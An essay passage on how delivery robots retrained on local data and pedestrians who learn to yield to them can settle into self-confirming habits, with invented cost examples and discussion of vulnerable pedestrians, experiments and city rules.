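Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model if the error formula is well behaved and people's behaviour changes only a little when the model does. Under similar conditions, that model is also close to the best one. Nobody has measured how strongly pedestrians respond to a change in a delivery robot's software, so it is unclear whether these results apply on a sidewalk.

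### Two habits that confirm themselves

In an invented example, a robot and a pedestrian reach a gap that only one can use at a time. The robot's operator loses 2 points if the robot waits. If the robot goes first, the operator loses nothing when the pedestrian yields and 5 points when the pedestrian doesn't. If a share p of people yield, the average loss from going first is 5 × (1 − p).

In one town, 30 percent of people yield to the robot. The penalty for going would be 3.5 points, so the robot waits. People see that robots wait and have no reason to start yielding. In another town, 80 percent have learned to yield, which lowers the penalty to 1 point, so the robot goes. People there see that it won't stop, and they keep yielding. The robot changes its choice only when the share of people who yield crosses 60 percent, so retraining it on local data changes neither its behavior nor people's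 in either town.

Both policies are stable, and each suits the people it meets. By the operator's penalties, the second town's habit is better, at 1 point per encounter instead of 2. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one. But engineers in the first town can't discover that the other habit is better from their data, which put the penalty for going at 3.5. If their robot always waits, they may not even have a good estimate of that penalty, because nobody gets the chance to yield to a robot that has already stopped.

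The operator's costs also exclude costs to pedestrians. If each act of yielding costs a pedestrian c points, the total cost in the second town is 1 + 0.8c, which is more than 2 when c exceeds 1.25. Failed attempts probably cost pedestrians something too, which would lower that threshold. A delivery log records how long the robot stood still but not how much people minded making way, so neither town's data can show which habit is better for everyone.

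The habit a town ends up with may depend on when the company retrains its robots. Suppose the company takes the policy from the second town to a new city where 30 percent of people yield, and that share rises by 10 percentage points a week as people get used to the robots. In the first three weeks, a robot loses 3.5, 3 and then 2.5 points by going first. If engineers refit the policy to data from any of those weeks, the robot starts to wait. By the fifth week, 70 percent of people yield and the robot loses only 1.5 points, so refitting with the same method would let it keep going first. Starship's move from campuses to city streets could in principle raise this problem, though the company hasn't said whether its robots learn when to go first.

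People could also respond in the opposite way. If they yielded to robots that waited and obstructed robots that didn't, a robot that waited would collect data in which most people yielded, and retraining on that data would make it go. People would then stop yielding, and the next retraining would make it wait again. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar mathematical example, in which retraining alternates between two models forever.

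### People who cannot step aside

Suppose that 2 percent of the people in the second town cannot easily step aside, and yield only 10 percent of the time. The overall share who yield falls from 80 to 78.6 percent, and the average cost of going rises from 1 to 1.07. That is still well below 2, so the robot goes.

For those 2 percent, going loses 4.5 points and waiting loses 2, so the robot makes the wrong choice every time it meets one of them. The average would change the robot's rule only if they made up more than 28 percent of encounters, or if the operator counted a failed attempt with one of them as a loss of about 57 points instead of 5. A collision like the one with the scooter rider in West Hollywood might deserve that weight, but an engineer would have to choose it, since it can't be derived from an average.

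The average cost could also fall because some of the people the robots serve worst stay away. If half of this group began to avoid streets with robots, the group would make up about 1 percent of encounters and the average cost would fall to about 1.04, making the company's figures look slightly better.

### Whether this is a problem at all

People's norms also form through mutual adaptation. Two strangers who keep meeting at the same narrow gate work out who goes first, and nobody objects that each learned from behaviour the other had adapted. In *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020), simulated vehicles at a junction learned which direction should stop when paths conflicted. They took about 25,000 time steps to develop the first norms and about 6,000 to develop new ones after the researchers reversed the traffic pattern. On this view, a norm of yielding to robots on the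 sidewalk is no more suspect than a norm of keeping to the right.

*TRACER* (2026), which presents a planning method for multiple robots, treats "bi-directional co-evolution" between people and robots as something designers should guide towards a stable and socially compatible result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a similar view, that a model's influence on people can be good. For example, a robot that always keeps left might teach people to expect it there, which would benefit both.

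But a delivery company has more influence over pedestrians than they have over it, unlike two strangers at a gate, whose influence over each other is roughly equal. The company can change a whole fleet with one software update and decides what its robots are programmed to minimize, whereas pedestrians adapt one at a time and have no say in that decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with enough of this influence can steer people towards behaviour that is more profitable for the firm. Yielding produced this way would be a poor basis for a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people could yield every day while believing that the robot ought to wait.

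*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) suggests that robots should adopt their partners' conventions, as a French driver in England should drive on the left. This is good advice as long as people act around the robot as they do around each other. If they have become used to moving aside for the robot, a robot that learns by watching them would mistake this for their usual convention.

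A second reply is that yielding inconveniences people very little. In *PopNavShift*'s simulations, the robot delayed the average pedestrian by about a second. If a pedestrian loses half a point by yielding in the invented example, the total loss in the second town is 1.4, and going first is still the better habit. This reply may well be right for most people on most sidewalks, but it is much less convincing for the 2 percent who can't yield without unreasonable difficulty.

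### Which steps researchers have observed

Field researchers have seen people make way for robots in several countries, and companies say they train software on fleet data. Those are the first two steps of the loop. No published field study shows that a company's policy became more assertive because people had yielded to it, or that people then yielded more because of the new policy.

The evidence for the remaining steps comes from models. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data in their main test of retraining, but they wrote the rule for how loan applicants would respond. Wang and colleagues' simulations give some support to one further step, that a robot can learn to rely on people yielding, but the simulated pedestrians never changed their habits in response.

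The loop may also be weaker in practice than in the example, because hand-written limits can stop a robot from becoming more assertive, whatever it learns from its data. Lichtenberg reported that Burk Chun, Serve's co-founder, says engineering decisions should put people's comfort ahead of the robot's efficiency. If Serve's formula included a large enough penalty for making people yield, its robots would wait even in a town where 80 percent of people made way. To test whether the loop is weaker in practice, a researcher would need the dates of a fleet's software updates, which only the companies have, and a count of who yielded before and after each one.

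### Data from before deployment

Engineers could learn how people treat one another before any robots arrive. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, did this with a computer game. In each round, one player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle approaching the same crossing, and they could only speed up or slow down. Players lost points for changing speed and earned 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the vehicle's player lost 100 points and the pedestrian's lost 150. Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds against one another without knowing who their opponent was.

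The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful rounds. In the successful ones, the outcome became clear early, one player gave way to the other, and whoever had the better starting position usually went first. Software that followed these principles then played people in real time. It scored nearly four times as much as a baseline version and 43 percent more than pairs of human players.

This is good evidence that software can use norms from human data without first training people to accommodate it. But the players pressed keys and had nothing at stake except points. The norm they followed also favored the vehicle, which went first more often from identical starting conditions, probably because the pedestrian's player had more to lose from a crash. A robot that learned this norm on a sidewalk might act as if frail people will give way, since they also have more to lose from a collision.

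Data collected before deployment also can't show how people will treat a robot, and they go out of date. Recordings of people walking with no robot present, like those of Agrawal and colleagues, would be useful mainly as a baseline.

Simulation is a partial substitute. Vaglio and colleagues trained their policy in "ghost mode", which prevents it from relying on people to step aside. According to Scott, Serve now tests its software in simulated reconstructions of real places, and Semafor's *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* describes Coco's robot practising in a digital replica of a city. But if engineers fit the simulated pedestrians to fleet recordings, those pedestrians will yield as readily as the recorded ones, and a policy trained among them will again learn to rely on people stepping aside.

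### Varying what the robot does

A company could make its robot act differently in a few randomly chosen encounters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data from a stable model generally don't show how another model would perform once people had adapted to it, so engineers have to try alternatives. Small adjustments may not be enough, since in the first town a robot that went first slightly more often would only get worse results.

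Randomly varying the robot's moves would show how people respond to an unusual move, given their present habits. If a robot that usually waits went first in 50 of 1,000 encounters, people would yield in about 15 of those 50, and engineers would correctly conclude that 30 percent of people yield. But they wouldn't learn that 80 percent might yield after months of robots that always went first, because people would keep the habits they had formed in the other 950 encounters.

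To measure a change in people's habits, a company would have to vary its robots' behaviour by neighbourhood for months at a time. Scott reports that Serve's fleet operates in more than 150 neighbourhoods across 20 cities, which is enough to divide at random. But residents walk between neighbourhoods, so some could encounter more than one version of the behaviour. None of them volunteered for the experiment either, and failed attempts would affect bystanders, including people who can't get out of the way. Varying something mild, such as how early the robot slows down, would be safer but might reveal less.

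### Measuring each group separately

In *PopNavShift*, even the controller that delayed people least delayed the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians by 2.80 seconds, more than four times the average, and the reactive controller delayed them by 5.13 seconds. A company that measured delays for the worst-affected tenth would notice problems that an average hides. It might still miss problems for the 2 percent of pedestrians who use mobility aids, because they could make up no more than a fifth of that tenth. The company would therefore also need separate figures for them, including how often they turn back.

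Acting on that figure could even save the operator money. If the robot recognised everyone in the 2 percent and waited for them, its average cost would fall from 1.07 to 1.02. But the saving is small. If the robot recognises nine in ten of them and waits needlessly for more than about 4.6 percent of everyone else, the separate rule costs more than it saves. An operator guided by its own costs might then drop the rule, even though the rule would still protect most of the group. A camera can also recognise a wheelchair far more easily than bad balance or poor eyesight.

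The robot could instead respond to what each person does. TRACER's planner carries out only the first part of a plan, observes how people react and updates its forecast for each of them. Such a robot could stop early for anyone who hadn't begun to step aside, without having to guess why. If most people then learned that the robot stops when they hold their course, the second town would gradually become like the first, which might be better for pedestrians.

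### Rules set by public bodies

A city could require robots to wait whenever there is room for only one, instead of letting them learn what to do from data. In the second town, the operator would lose about 1 extra point per encounter, and the 2 percent would benefit from the first day onward. Companies already correct some behaviour with fixed rules, such as the ban on driving through bus shelters that GRASP Lab reported at Coco.

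A blanket rule to yield can make robots too timid. When Yang and colleagues told language models to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first, collisions fell, but the models crossed first less often than people did. A robot that waits for everyone could also block a busy sidewalk for a long time, so the rule would have to specify where the robot waits and how much width it leaves free.

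People would adapt to the rule too. Once they knew that robots had to wait, fewer would yield, and a survey a year later might find much stronger support for the rule simply because residents had got used to it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that institutions should respond to such effects by staying involved rather than looking for a final equilibrium. A city could, for example, grant permits for a limited period, ask residents before the robots arrive who should go first, and ask again at each renewal. It would have to contact people at home to include those who had stopped using the sidewalk.
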